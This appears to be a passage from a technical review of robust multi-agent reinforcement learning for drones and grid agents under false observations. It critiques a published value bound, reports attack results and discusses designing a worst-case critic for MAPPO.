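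The last limit is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's action caused a result. Suppose drones A and B each lose 1 point in a near-collision, which happens whenever A doesn't slow down, whatever B does. A slows down half the time, so B's critic predicts −0.5 on average. When A slows down, B gets 0, so B's advantage is +0.5, and PPO makes B's latest action more probable although it had no effect. These errors cancel out over many samples but make training noisier. COMA avoids them by comparing B's action with B's other possible actions while keeping A's action fixed, which gives an advantage of 0. But COMA needs a critic that takes every agent's action as input, and the drones' critic does not.

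### Testing the drone bounds

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from acting on a false observation. Let B be an upper limit on the average stability penalty, and let Q_max be the largest absolute action value. Their Proposition 1 states that if a drone acts once on a false observation and on correct ones afterwards, its value changes on average by at most

$$Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

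The proof follows the first part of the earlier action-stability bound, with the action value in place of the reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the total variation distance.

Corollary 2 adds up these losses over all later steps, each of which has a probability R of a false observation:

$$\mathbb{E}[V - V_{\text{rob}}] \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, the right-hand side is 34.65 × 0.141 × Q_max, or about 4.9 Q_max. If Q_max bounds the absolute value of every return a drone could get, with or without an attack, two returns can differ by at most Q_max, because the drones' rewards are never positive. The bound falls below this maximum only if B is less than about 0.0004. The published results do not include the value of B that training achieved.

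#### A corollary about a different quantity

The larger problem is that Corollary 2 does not follow from Proposition 1. The robust value V_rob assumes that, with probability R, the drone's future value is the critic's value of the false state. Subtracting it from the ordinary value gives

$$V(S) - V_{\text{rob}}(S) = \gamma R\ \mathbb{E}\Big[V(S') - \min_{\Xi} V(\Xi)\Big]$$

This compares being in the true state S′ with being in the false state Ξ, but Proposition 1 is about acting on Ξ while remaining in the true state.

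A policy that always keeps the same speed shows that Corollary 2 is false as stated. Its actions never depend on its observations, so false observations do the drone no harm. B is therefore 0, and V and V_rob should be equal under the corollary. Suppose the drone is 150 m from its only neighbour, both fly at the same speed, and two steps of the run remain. After the next step, the true state is worth −0.07. A position error of 60 m can make the distance look like 90 m, and a state with that distance would be worth about −1.08. With R = 0.35, V and V_rob differ by 0.99 × 0.35 × 1.01 ≈ 0.35.

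The sum in the proof can bound the return that a drone actually loses. By the performance difference lemma, this loss is the sum of the losses from each action the drone takes on a false observation. The same formula limits it if B limits the average stability penalty over the states that the drone visits under attack, and the first false observation comes at the next step. This bound is still too large to be informative at the values tested above.

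### A worst-case critic for multi-agent PPO

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give multi-agent PPO a critic that estimates the worst-case value under false observations. The closest methods regularise the agents' actions, train on false observations, or estimate the worst case for another kind of uncertainty.

Ahmed combines the first two approaches for four agents that must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid. The agents share one PPO policy, and each sees only a five-by-five window. Adv-PPO trains this policy on some false observations, adds the action-stability penalty and keeps the version that does best under attack. The full method adds MACER, a term that encourages the policy to keep the same preferred action under random noise. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals.

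| Training | No attack | Mean over 21 attack settings | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

Ahmed attributes PPO's lowest score, 2.5 per cent, to a one-step gradient attack at a perturbation radius of 0.20. Yet 72.5 per cent of the agents succeeded under a ten-step attack with five random starts at the same radius. Longer searches usually do more harm, so the lowest score may come from another setting, such as one that erases part of the observation. Under the ten-step attack, the full method beat PPO by 10 percentage points at a radius of 0.20 and by 33 points at 0.30.

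*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin, Nie and Hou, 2025) trains MAPPO on adversarial observations, gradually increasing the noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and Zhou) trains agents against a stochastic attacker that learns, and tests them on the game StarCraft II and on driving. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses attacks by an information measure rather than by their effect on value.

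Two other papers do use worst-case action values. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) takes the worst case over possible models of the environment. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (2025) takes it over changes in the reward. Neither calculates which actions a false observation could cause.

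#### What it would take to build one

MAPPO would need a second critic, trained on the shared target given earlier, that takes the true state and all the agents' actions as input. Finding the minimum is the hard part, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three possible actions each, six drones have 729 joint actions and 20 drones have about 3.5 billion.

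ERNIE-A uses a greedy search that changes one agent's action at a time, which takes far fewer evaluations. This search would fail with the two robots that can each stop the vehicle. It would return 10 instead of the worst-case value of −100, because hiding the obstacle from only one robot doesn't lower the value.

Another way to simplify the search is to write the team's value as a sum with one term per agent, so that each agent's worst action can be found separately. But no such sum can represent the vehicle example, because if one missed obstacle doesn't change the team's value, the sum implies that two don't either.

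The exact search would be practical if the attacker could affect fewer agents at once. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes small errors that affect every agent from larger errors that affect only one. If at most one of 20 drones receives a false observation at each step, the critic needs to compare only 41 joint actions: the normal one and two alternatives for each drone.

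Even an accurate worst-case critic might not be enough. WocaR has not worked consistently with SAC, and *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) suggests that this is because the policy is never exposed to attacks while it is improving. Off-policy methods for teams, such as MADDPG, could have the same problem.

The critic would also miss any drop in performance that the reward doesn't reflect. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained independent PPO agents to play a simulated piano and added Gaussian noise to their observations. The agents' training reward stayed close to its usual level, but their F1 score, which measures how accurately they played the notes, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15.
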